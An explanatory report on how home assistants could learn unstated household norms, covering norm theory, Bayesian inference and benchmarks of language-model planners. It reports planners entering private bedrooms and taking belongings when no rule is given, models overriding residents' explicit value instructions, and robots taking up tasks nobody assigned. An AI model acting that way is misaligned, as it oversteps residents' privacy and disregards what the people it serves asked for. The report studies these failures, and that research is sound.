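# Learning household norms that residents never state and may not agree on

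## What household norms are and why they go unsaid

A household norm is a rule that the members of a home expect one another to follow and may object to someone breaking. People who live together have many such norms and have put few of them into words. A visitor learns them by watching and by making mistakes. An assistant, in this report, is a robot or software agent that acts in the home on the residents' behalf. It starts out knowing as little about the home as a visitor does, but it stays, and it may handle everyone's belongings all day.

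Ana and Ben are a couple, and Ana's mother Carmen lives with them. All three people, and any figures about them, are invented. In their home, shoes stay on the rack by the door. Ana thinks whoever cooks should wash the pans the same evening, but Ben leaves them to soak until morning and sees nothing wrong with it. A closed bedroom door means keep out. The heating stays low. Nobody has ever said any of this aloud. These are tacit norms, meaning norms that people follow or enforce without having stated them.

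Robots that could violate such norms have begun to reach real homes. In September 2026 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not been trained in, finishing the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Tau Robotics hires out cleaning humanoids at $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 San Francisco households (CBS News, 2026, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*). In November China Mobile exhibited a robot dog that turns on the air conditioner when its owner comes home, based on the weather and the owner's habits (苏, 2026, *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, "When will home robots come through the door?").

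That dog would have trouble at Ana's on the first cold evening, because it acts on one person's habits and the temperature of a shared home concerns everyone who lives there.

### Norms, habits, preferences and stated rules

A habit is something a person regularly does that nobody expects of them. Ben drinks his coffee standing at the kitchen window every morning, and if he sat down tomorrow, neither of the others would care. But if he left his boots in the hall, Ana would carry them to the rack and put them down hard. Her reaction is a sanction, a response that marks conduct as wrong. Sanctions range from a rebuke to a sigh or quietly redoing the job.

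A preference is what one person would like, whether or not they think others owe it to them. Carmen would like the radio on at breakfast, but she doesn't feel wronged when Ben leaves it off. Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, distinguishes preferences from norms using the example of greetings. Someone who waves their hands wildly at new acquaintances instead of shaking hands is expressing a preference, and the waving could become a norm only if other people took it up and came to expect it.

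A rule that somebody has stated may no longer be a norm. For example, a note on the fridge might ban phones at dinner while all three residents eat with a phone beside the plate. An assistant that enforced the note would be holding residents to a rule that nobody in the home expects anyone to keep.

### What people expect of one another

Since a norm and a habit can produce exactly the same conduct, the difference has to lie somewhere else. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri puts it in people's expectations. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm relative to a type of situation and a population, which may be as small as a few people. A rule is a norm for that population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and applies, and prefer to follow it provided that they hold two beliefs:

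- that enough of the others follow it (she calls these empirical expectations);
- that enough of the others expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people need no more than this. Others conform only if they also think that those who expect it of them want them to comply and may punish or reward them.

The preference is conditional. If a person stopped believing that others kept the rule, or that others expected them to keep it, they would no longer want to keep it. Tooth-brushing doesn't qualify, because people brush their teeth whatever the neighbours do. Bicchieri also reserves the term for situations where people's interests partly conflict but everyone can still gain from cooperating. She thinks the number of members that counts as "enough" varies, but she expects it to be all of them in a fairly small group.

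The shoes fit this account well. Left to himself, Ben would kick his off in the hall, but he uses the rack because Ana and Carmen do and because he thinks they expect him to. Norms apply to types of situation, and the three have never had to decide whether this one covers a plumber's boots or shoes dripping from the rain.

A closed bedroom door involves both a convention and a norm. People take it to mean "keep out" and not "there's a draught" because of what Bicchieri calls a convention, which they follow without sacrifice because they mainly want to use the same signal as everyone else. Staying out is a norm, because it can mean giving up something you want, such as the phone charger you left inside. This norm is also a prohibition, and prohibitions are hard to learn by watching. An assistant might see no one open a closed bedroom door for a month simply because no one wanted anything from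 the room. Bicchieri argues that we cannot attribute the absence of a behaviour to a prohibition without finding out what people believe and expect. Newcomers to a country learn its uncodified prohibitions, such as the one against staring at passers-by, by trial and error.

The heating is harder to interpret, because a thermostat left at 18 °C all winter fits two explanations equally well. All three residents may endorse a norm of thrift, or each may privately want 20 °C but leave the dial alone because of what they suppose the other two expect. Social psychologists call the second case pluralistic ignorance, in which people think their own view is unusual because everyone's public behaviour, including their own, contradicts it. The low heating would still be a norm on Bicchieri's definition, which depends only on what people believe about one another, even if those beliefs are false. But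 in the second case, an assistant that concluded that the residents like 18 °C would be wrong about all three.

The remaining rule, about the pans, doesn't meet the definition. Of the three residents, Ben doesn't accept the rule and nobody has asked Carmen. Ana washes her own pans whether or not Ben washes his, so her preference isn't conditional in the way Bicchieri requires, and it looks more like what Bicchieri calls a personal norm. Still, Ana expects Ben to wash his pans too, and she sighs when she finds the frying pan in the sink. An assistant has to take that expectation into account even though it is hers alone.

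### Why nobody says them

Residents mostly leave household norms unsaid because they have no occasion to state them. If the shoes are already on the rack, nobody brings them up. Bicchieri argues that people usually follow norms as default rules that a familiar situation triggers, without deliberating, and become aware of the beliefs and wishes behind them only when something challenges those beliefs or wishes. Her example is a person who tells the truth more or less automatically. That person has probably never considered whether they would still do so if everyone else systematically lied, and would have to work out the answer when asked. Coggins adds that people pick norms up by immersion and imitation, generally without noticing. If an assistant asked Ben during setup to list the rules of the house, he could answer honestly and leave out nearly everything that matters.

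A norm becomes visible when someone breaks it, though not reliably. Coggins describes sanctions that run from disapproving looks to physical violence, depending on how necessary the group considers the norm. At home they tend to be quiet, and Bicchieri notes that people may not enforce a social norm at all. A norm can also affect what people do without anyone being seen to keep or break it. Her extreme example comes from Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers bound by norms of reciprocity, who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Ben might do something similar on a small scale by making toast on the evenings when he is too tired to face Ana about the pans. The sink would be empty, and a camera would not show that the norm had affected what he made.

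Saying a norm out loud can also give offence. Telling Carmen "please don't come in when the door is shut" suggests that she might have done so, though she never has. If Ana tells Ben to wash the pans tonight, she puts herself in the position of giving him orders. This argument rests on ordinary experience, not measurement. The nearest evidence is about friendships. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Family and Relational Rules*, Goodwin and Lee (1994) asked Chinese and British respondents which topics were taboo between friends, and the Chinese respondents had more. So people keep rules about what one may bring up, and the rules differ between cultures, but this doesn't establish that household norms are among the taboo subjects.

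Residents may still be able to state these norms when asked about them. *Do's and Don'ts* (Wood and Beck, 2023), a study decades older than its online posting date, treated Denis Wood's living room as a set of 70 objects. Robert Beck went through the objects separately with Wood, his wife Ingrid, and his sons, aged 11 and 9, asking each of them "What are the rules for the door?", then for the couch, the mantelpiece and so on. The screen door and the door behind it accounted for 23 rules. The book-length account, Wood and Beck's *Home Rules*, lists 223 rules for the whole room, or about three per object.

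The study covers only one family, and an unusual one in that the father was studying his own living room. People also put more into words in homes with children than in homes without, and Wood and Beck were specifically interested in the do's and don'ts that children hear. The residents of a three-adult home like Ana's might well have as many rules but have spoken far fewer of them. The total of 223 rules also doesn't show how many all four family members would have accepted. The method carries over best to other homes. Asking about one object at a time got a nine-year-old and three other people to produce many rules, and asking them separately gave each a chance to answer differently.

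Larger surveys cover more people in less detail. *Family and Relational Rules* summarises one by Mikulincer, Weller and Florian (1993), which collected reports from 350 Jewish and 504 Arab high-school students in Israel. The Arab students recounted more rules restricting their conduct, and in both groups girls reported more restrictions than boys on dating and on leaving the house. These are teenagers' own accounts of what their families forbade, so they are little help in learning norms about pans or thermostats. They suggest that the number of rules depends on the community a family belongs to, and that members of one home can be held to different rules. An assistant that learned a single list of house rules would miss these differences between members.

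### Putting wishes and evidence into numbers

To act on any of this, software needs to represent what a resident wants. It usually does so with a reward function, a formula that scores states of the world by how much someone wants them. Suppose Ana's score for an evening drops by 4 points for every pan still dirty at bedtime and by 1 point for every ten minutes of clatter in the kitchen after dinner. Ben's drops by 1 point per pan and by 3 points per ten minutes of clatter. There are two pans, and washing them takes ten minutes. For Ana, washing scores −1 and leaving them scores −8. For Ben, washing scores −3 and leaving them scores −2. An assistant using Ana's function would wash the pans, while one using Ben's would leave them. The points have no unit, and doubling all of Ben's would not change any of his choices, so Ana's −8 cannot be meaningfully compared with Ben's −2.

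Those scores depend only on the state of the kitchen. Someone following a norm also cares about what the other person does, so the formula has to include that too. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In a household version, Ana and Ben cook on alternate evenings, and each either washes their own pans that night or leaves them. Here is how Ben would rank the outcomes as each of three types of person Bicchieri describes.

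| Outcome | Self-interested Ben | Benevolent Ben | Norm-following Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wash | second | best | best |
| Ben washes, Ana leaves hers | worst | third | worst |
| Ben leaves his, Ana washes | best | worst | third |
| Neither washes | third | second | second |

The self-interested Ben leaves his pans unwashed whatever Ana does. The benevolent Ben and the norm-following Ben both wash if Ana washes and leave their pans if she leaves hers. They differ only over whether it is worse for Ben alone to wash or for Ana alone to wash, and that difference would never appear in a record of who washed what. This matters for every method that infers a reward function from behaviour, because several functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. A soaking pan also doesn't prove that the real Ben is selfish, because he may follow norms conscientiously but not know that this one exists.

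Uncertainty of this kind calls for a way to weigh evidence, and Bayes' rule in its odds form is the handiest. Let N be the hypothesis that someone in this home expects clean pans by bedtime, and E a new observation. Then

$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(\text{not } N \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid \text{not } N)}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from the prior, which is the probability the assistant assigns to the norm before it has evidence from this home. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the norm holds than if it does not. Multiplying them gives the updated odds.

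Suppose the assistant starts with a prior of one in five that the norm holds, or odds of 1 to 4. At ten in the evening Ana looks into the sink, sees a pan and sighs. The assistant estimates that a resident would sigh on 30% of such evenings if the norm held and on 5% if it did not, since people sigh for other reasons too. The likelihood ratio is 30/5 = 6, so the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A second sigh the next night would multiply the odds by 6 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%, but only if the two sighs are independent evidence. If Ana has a bad back this week, it could explain both sighs, and the second would add much less evidence than the first.

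If Ana had looked into the sink that first evening and said nothing, the ratio would have been 70/95, or about 0.74, and the probability would have fallen from 20% to about 16%. Seven such evenings in a row would lower it to about 3% if they were independent, but they may well not be. If Ana minds the pans but isn't someone who sighs, her silence on the seventh evening adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first, and an assistant that applied the ratio seven times would wrongly dismiss a norm she holds.

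## What models already assume about life in a home

In the last example, the assistant started with a prior probability of one in five that somebody expects clean pans by bedtime. Assumptions like this about homes in general now usually come from a model trained on huge amounts of human writing and pictures. People complain online about flatmates, ask strangers whether they were wrong to open a daughter's letter, and describe family dinners in novels. A model that learns to predict this material also learns a lot about what people approve of.

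Models are good at estimating how appropriate people, on average, find everyday behaviour. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as flirting at a family dinner, whose appropriateness 555 Americans had rated from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, estimated the average ratings with a mean error of 0.68 points, and every participant was further off. The comparison was slightly unfair to the participants, who gave their own opinions while the model estimated the average. But *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) had 320 people estimate the average too, and the six models it tested still clearly beat the average person.

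Some of the mistakes are odd. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while the Americans rated it 7.7. Different models also tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their ratings helped little in the 2026 study. People's errors differ more from person to person, and combining people's ratings with models' did better than using either alone. The study was about national averages, but it suggests that a second model would be a poor check on the first at Ana's, and that asking Carmen would be a better one.

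This general knowledge helps most on the first day. An assistant that already expects people to mind if it reads their post or vacuums at three in the morning doesn't have to learn by making those mistakes. The knowledge helps least with something like the pans, where homes differ and an average across them hides the difference.

### How far the prior travels

Models know less about how everyday norms differ between countries. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares those answers with estimates from four models. Within any one society, the models ordered the situations well, with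 average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But they underestimated the differences between societies by more than half and were poor at identifying which societies were stricter (average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33). GPT-5 did fairly well on kissing (0.62) but hardly better than chance on talking (0.07), and most household norms concern behavior as mundane as talking.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States, and the fourth model's were closest to its answers for Australia. A developer who doesn't say where the home is will therefore tend to get answers that fit the model's idea of an English-speaking country.

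Those surveys asked about people's conduct, but people may hold a robot to different norms. The best direct comparison is *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019), which presented 15 household dilemmas online to 301 American and 435 Chinese participants. Each dilemma involved a conflict between two or three norms from a list of ten, and participants rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Here are some of the average ratings.

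| What the robot might do | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Burst into the bathroom in an emergency | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Knock first in an emergency | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Interrupt dinner to warn of a guest's allergy | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| Say nothing about the allergy | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Ask for missing payment details when ordering groceries | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| Look the details up in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 |

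The American and Chinese groups both most wanted the robot to tell only the owner about the allergy, and both preferred it to ask for the payment details. They differed most on whether the robot should keep quiet, which Li and colleagues attribute to food allergies being rarer and taken less seriously in Asia. Some of the other differences may not be due to nationality, because the Americans were on average ten years older and the Chinese sample had more women.

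The spread within each country matters more for a single home. Ratings for bursting into the bathroom had a standard deviation of nearly 2 points in both samples, and nationality accounted for only 3.9% of the variation, compared with 39% for saying nothing about the allergy. Knowing a resident's country would therefore help an assistant a lot in predicting their view on the allergy, but hardly at all on the bathroom, where two people in the same home could easily differ by more than the two national averages do.

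### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

A model may know that people dislike strangers in their bedrooms and still send a robot into one. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks. The tasks covered five kinds of norm: public rules, etiquette, care of shared resources, privacy and ownership, and social relationships, such as giving an older person the seat. In every scene, a planner (a model that turns a picture and a request into a list of actions) could do what was asked while either keeping or breaking a norm that the request didn't mention. In one task, a friend wants help finding a ball that is lying in someone else's bedroom. The planner can tell the friend where the ball is, or it can walk in and take it.

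Only actions counted, so a planner that wrote about privacy and then entered the bedroom failed. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) each attempted every scene with no hint, with a hint naming the kind of norm ("Please follow traffic rules"), and with the rule itself. Without a hint, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. Naming the kind of norm raised the rate of doing both to 34.5%, and stating the rule raised it to 50.6%.

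The tasks closest to Ana's home varied a great deal. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the planners kept the norm.

| Norm | No hint | Kind of norm named | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the dish after eating | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Put the mop back after use | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Turn off a running tap | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
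| Leave a friend's belongings alone | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| All eleven tasks | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |

The bedroom row is the worrying one. The planners mostly stayed out when they were given the rule, so they were able to, but without it they almost never did. The dish row is weaker evidence of a fault. Zhao and colleagues treated washing up after a snack as a norm and scored every unwashed bowl as a breach. Ben would fail that test every time, and in a home where everyone lived like Ben, the planners' score of zero would reflect correct behaviour.

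Zhao and colleagues tested whether giving a planner more norms helps. With five entries retrieved from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 norms tied to situations, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 24.5% of trials, against 21.6% with no hint. A written description of the relevant parts of the scene, with no rule in it, raised this to 67.1%, nearly as high as the 70.4% it reached with the rule. The most likely explanation is that the model already had the general norms but was missing the step from the picture to the norm. Given five retrieved entries, the planner must still work out whether any of them fits. A sentence pointing out that people are already standing in line at the counter supplies most of the missing information.

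The gap is probably smaller than it looks, though. Nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have caused part of the failure. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answer, and in the one for the bedroom they told the planner to "consider whether you should enter", which comes close to stating the norm.

A fairer test used a small model trained to write its own hints from the picture and the request. With these hints, Gemini followed the norm in 50.2% of trials. Even here, some of the gain came from memory, because the small model had trained on pictures of the same eleven tasks. When it wrote hints without the picture, Gemini still followed the norm in 36.7% of trials.

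Developers can easily apply this lesson. Before the assistant fetches anything at Ana's, it can have its model write down whose room this is, who is in it and whose things are lying about, and then ask the model what the residents would expect. A longer list of general etiquette would probably help less.

### What models put first when norms collide

Some norms conflict, so even an assistant that noticed all of them would still have to decide how to act when they do. If Carmen has gone quiet behind her closed door, the assistant has to weigh her safety against her privacy, and here too a model already tends to favor one side.

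Han, Kim and Jo (2026) measured such leanings in *RobotValues*. They took profiles of real respondents from an international survey of values, added a room and a time of day, and had language models write a household situation in which a robot must choose what to do. The models then proposed up to 17 actions per situation, each starting from a different value. These values combined the ten norms from the Chinese and US survey with another list of values for robots. Language models then described how each person in the scene would react to each action, and a model used those reactions to identify the value that the action prioritizes. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view. After automatic filtering and about 30 hours of image review by one team member, 8,707 of the original 16,000 scenes remained, with 59,612 actions.

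Ten models that take both pictures and text, all in use in robotics, chose an action in each scene five times, with the options in a different order each time. To rank the values, Han and colleagues counted the chosen action's value as having beaten the values of the actions left unchosen, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This gives every value a weight *w* such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

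If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1 (invented numbers), a model would choose safety over privacy three times in four. In the actual results, safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) had high weights across the models, while privacy and the safeguarding of sensitive information had low weights in most of them.

Language models wrote both the situations and the reactions, with no real residents involved. One of the profiles is of a married Libyan woman of 53 who lives with a parent-in-law. Since models understate the differences between societies, her imagined household may well react much like an American one. There is also no correct answer to check the ranking against. Putting safety first is often right, and the scenes contain plenty of hazards. But the ranking fits with the bedroom result in NormAct, and both suggest that a model's assumptions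 about privacy most need correcting.

A resident might try to correct these assumptions by telling the assistant to put privacy first. Han and colleagues tested this kind of instruction. When the named value matched what a model would have chosen anyway, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two conflicted, it did so only 13% to 25% of the time, which is no better overall than choosing at random (about 20%). The instruction did change some choices, because a model that ignored it and repeated its first choice would have scored close to zero.

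That result comes from small models, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The test did not include large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Training can also improve small models. After training on some of the scenes, one of the smallest models raised its score on conflicting instructions from 18% to 78% in scenes it had not seen, though the same process had generated those scenes. A developer who wants to run a small model inside the robot, perhaps to keep video of the home off the internet, should test how it handles conflicting instructions before relying on spoken ones.

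### How strong to make the prior

The strength of a prior is the amount of evidence it takes to overturn it. Suppose the assistant gives 95% to the norm that it should stay out of a closed bedroom, or odds of 19 to 1. It then sees Carmen open Ana's closed door without knocking, and Ana carries on talking as if nothing had happened. Say this is four times as likely if there is no such norm. One such visit brings the probability down to 83%, a second to 54% and a third to 23%. Had the assistant started at 99.9%, it would still be at 94% after three visits, and from 100% it would never move at all. (These figures are illustrative, and they assume that what Ana accepts from her mother she would accept from a machine. She may not.)

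A model's prior about a household norm should depend first on how much homes differ. If nearly all homes share the norm, a high prior is accurate. Homes differ a lot over pans, thermostats and the radio at breakfast, and evidence arrives every day, so the prior should be weak enough for a week or two of observation to outweigh it. Mistakes about these norms are also easy to undo.

An assistant should start with a strong prior toward respecting privacy and other people's belongings. Most of these norms are prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching, and the assistant can't test them without breaking them. The models' own leanings are also wrong here. The planners in NormAct did much better when given the rule, so a developer should write these norms into the assistant's instructions instead of relying on it to infer them. The instructions should make an exception for danger. Participants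 in both countries of the 2019 survey were more willing to have the robot enter the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe.

It is usually better to make an assistant cautious by weighting mistakes heavily than by raising its probability for a norm to 99.9%. Suppose wrongly opening Carmen's post is 100 times as bad as bothering her with a question. Then the assistant should ask whenever the chance that she would object is above 1%, so an honest estimate of 60% is already enough to stop it from opening the envelope without asking. Inflating the probability would also lead the assistant to dismiss evidence against the norm. If Carmen tells Ben to open her letters while she's out, an assistant that is almost certain of the norm will treat this as a one-off exception and learn nothing from it.

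When an assistant's prior is too strong, the first sign is that residents' corrections don't change its behavior. For example, Ben puts his pan back to soak three nights in a row, and the assistant washes it again on the fourth. The assistant's records will also show overconfidence. If it predicts residents' reactions with 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time, it is relying on assumptions about homes in general instead of evidence from this one.

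Failing to do the task can also be a symptom of the problem. In NormAct, planners given the rule about a friend's belongings left them alone in every trial, but in about four trials out of ten they also never asked the friend for a drink, which was the whole task. Developers can test for the problem before the assistant is used in a home by giving it a house rule that runs against custom and checking whether its behaviour changes. *LUDIUS* (2026) does this with a rule that children are served before their elders.

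## Inferring what residents want from the state of the home

On its first evening at Ana's, an assistant hasn't yet watched anyone do anything, but it can see six pairs of shoes on the rack and an unbroken vase on the hall table that three adults have walked past for years. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a scene like this is evidence of what people want, because its residents have already arranged it partly to suit themselves.

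In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. A robot whose only objective is to reach the door would break the vase on its way. But if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, and if she wanted it broken, it would already be broken. An intact vase in a busy room therefore suggests that someone takes care not to break it.

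The state of a home is evidence of what residents want when keeping it that way takes effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, contrast an intact vase with a dusty one. Keeping a vase intact takes care, so few people would do it without some reason. Dust settles whatever the resident wants, so a dusty vase is no sign that the resident likes dust.

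People make such inferences about rooms without training. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 Americans 23 small floor plans, each with a pile of cookie crumbs. The participants judged which corner the person who dropped the crumbs had been heading for, and which door they had come in by if there were several. A model that reconstructed possible paths through the crumbs, favouring efficient ones, predicted the average answers closely (a correlation of 0.94). People also usually take order as a sign that somebody has been there, but Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that this tendency disappears or even reverses when something like gravity could have produced the order. The coats at Ana's, for example, would hang straight whether or not anyone wanted them to.

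### Reconstructing the past, step by step

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, normally using demonstrations that record what the person did in each situation. Shah and colleagues' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses only the final scene, so it must account for every way that scene could have come about.

RLSP describes each state *s* of the room by a list of features *f*(*s*), which the programmer chooses, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them:

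$$r(s;\theta)=\theta^{T}f(s)=\theta_1f_1(s)+\theta_2f_2(s)+\dots$$

In the vase room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each door. The robot has to find the weights θ. A weight of −5 on broken vases would mean that Alice loses 5 points for every broken vase at each step.

Alice is also noisily rational. She usually picks the better action, and she slips most often when little is at stake:

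$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{Q_t(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_t(s,a';\theta)}}$$

Here *Q* is the total reward she can expect from now until the end of the period if she takes action *a* now. Suppose her only options are to put her shoes on the rack or drop them in the hall. She uses the rack about 95% of the time if it is worth 3 points more to her, and half the time if both options are worth the same. Doubling a person's points does matter in this model, because she then slips less often.

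The robot also needs to know how the world responds to actions. Write $\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into *s′*. A possible past, τ, is a sequence of states and actions covering the *T* steps before the robot arrived, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its steps. The robot sees only the last state, *s*₀, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

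$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

RLSP then looks for the weights that make the observed scene most probable. It starts from a guess, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability fastest), takes a small step that way and repeats. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

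In words, the robot works out for each possible past how the weights should change to make that past more likely, and then averages these changes, giving most influence to the pasts that best explain the scene. If every action has a single certain outcome, the change for one past is simple:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(\tau\mid\theta)=\sum_{t}f(s_t)-\mathcal{F}(s_{-T})$$

The sum counts the features that Alice met along that past. $\mathcal{F}$ is the count the robot would expect from the same starting point if its current weights were right. Suppose the robot first guesses that Alice doesn't care about vases. The Alice it simulates then breaks the vase fairly often. Because a broken vase stays broken, no past that ends with an intact vase contains a broken one. The actual count of broken vases is therefore lower than the expected count, so the weight on broken vases drops below zero. It keeps falling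 until the simulated Alice is careful enough, or until a prior that favours small weights stops it.

The more often a resident has crossed the hall, the stronger the evidence from an intact vase there that the resident cares about it. Suppose a resident who didn't care would knock the vase over on one crossing in ten, and a resident who did care on one in a thousand. After 20 crossings, the vase is still whole with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favor of caring. After five crossings, the ratio is only 1.7. For a vase on a high shelf that nobody goes near, the ratio is 1, so finding it intact is no evidence of whether the resident cares.

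### Five test rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. In each room, the robot's instructions left out something Alice wanted, and the robot acted on a combination of the instructions and the reward it had inferred. The researchers compared this robot with three others. The first only followed the instructions. The second also lost points for any change in the room's features. The third had a relative reachability penalty instead, which took away points whenever the robot made states harder to reach than they would have been had it done nothing.

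| Room | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instructions | succeeds | if penalty is small | if penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
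| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalised for change breaks it immediately, because a broken train's location stops changing. RLSP puts no weight on the train's location, since that depends on the track and does not help explain Alice's behaviour.

The apple room has three trees and a basket, and the robot has no instructions. The basket was empty when Alice began and now holds two apples. A robot using RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket and continues picking them. The penalties used by the other robots can only discourage them from acting.

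In the battery room, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. One of the two batteries is gone, and the train is running. Both penalties count using a battery as damage, so robots with these penalties let the train stop unless they are instructed to keep it running. RLSP keeps it running with or without that instruction. It also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because a person who wanted to get rid of batteries would have left almost the same scene.

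In the last room, the robot's route goes straight over the vase, and RLSP breaks it. Alice's route was well away from the vase, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. An assistant has the same problem whenever it goes where residents don't. If it cleans behind Carmen's wardrobe and finds something intact there, it can't infer that anyone has been protecting it.

These are demonstrations in rooms designed to bring out particular properties, and Shah and colleagues tuned the balance between instructions and inferred reward for every method. The demonstrations show that one scene can contain this information, but not how often a real home does. The apple room also raises a doubt, which Shah and colleagues share, about whether a robot should take up tasks nobody gave it. A half-finished pile of ironing at Ana's is decent evidence that somebody wants the ironing done,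 but they may not want a robot to do it.

### When the assistant is wrong about the past

In the main tests, the robot knew exactly where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues also ran RLSP with every starting state equally likely, which is closer to what an assistant faces in a new home. The robot then inferred a smaller penalty for broken vases, because it considered many pasts in which Alice never went near the vase. It still avoided the vase, picked the apples and powered the train.

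Not knowing where Alice started even helped the robot in two rooms. When it knew her starting point, it gave carpets a small positive weight because the few routes she could have taken crossed them. This error almost disappeared when her starting point was unknown. The robot also stopped breaking the far-away vase, because it now considered that Alice might have started at the purple door, in which case she would have had to walk round the vase.

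The time horizon *T*, the number of steps the robot assumes Alice has been acting, matters more. If the robot assumes that she has taken only one or two actions, almost any wish could explain them, and it learns little. If it assumes too long a period, it still infers what to avoid but gets worse at inferring which tasks she wants done. Picking only two apples in 100 steps, for example, would make Alice seem uninterested in apples. The battery scene becomes even stranger, since she would have had to wait until the 98th step to put the battery in.

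Shah and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the prohibitions, but in their rooms Alice really did want the vase intact, so overestimating the evidence could only push the robot towards the right answer. With the invented figures for Ana's hall, an assistant that assumed 40 crossings when there had been 20 would compute a likelihood ratio of 65 instead of 8. If everyone disliked the vase and had missed it only by chance, the assistant would be far too confident that they valued it.

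### Whose shoes, whose norm

The shoe rack is an easier case to calculate, because each pair is either on it or not. (All the figures are again invented.) Suppose that if the residents care about keeping shoes on the rack, each pair is there with probability 0.95, and that if they don't care, the probability is 0.5. All six pairs are there, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.95^6}{0.5^6}=\frac{0.735}{0.0156}\approx 47$$

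From even odds, the assistant arrives at 47 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98 that the residents care.

This calculation treats the six pairs as separate pieces of evidence and the residents as one person. Suppose instead that Ana puts everyone's shoes away each night and forgets one night in twenty. The rack is then full in the morning with probability of about 0.95, compared with 0.74 if the three residents each look after their own shoes. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is only 1.3, and it depends on the invented rate of forgetting. If each resident missed the rack only one time in a hundred, the difference would vanish. Both explanations fit a full rack far better than indifference does. The assistant can therefore be nearly certain that somebody in the home cares where the shoes go, but it has learned almost nothing about whether Ben does.

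It would help if the assistant checked the hall at seven in the evening, after Ben had come home and before Ana had done her round, when his boots might be lying on the floor. A morning photograph can't show this, however sharp.

People can sometimes tell how many visitors a room has had. In another of Lopez-Brau and colleagues' experiments, participants judged from the positions of two piles of crumbs whether one or two people had been there. Unlike crumbs, which mark where someone walked, shoes on a rack don't show who carried them there. Cameras that pick up heat or ultraviolet traces can recover some of this information. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) describes a method built on this idea. It notes that countless pasts could have produced the same ordinary photograph, and that traces of recent contact rule many of them out. Those traces fade within seconds or minutes, so by morning there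 would be no sign that Ana had handled Ben's boots.

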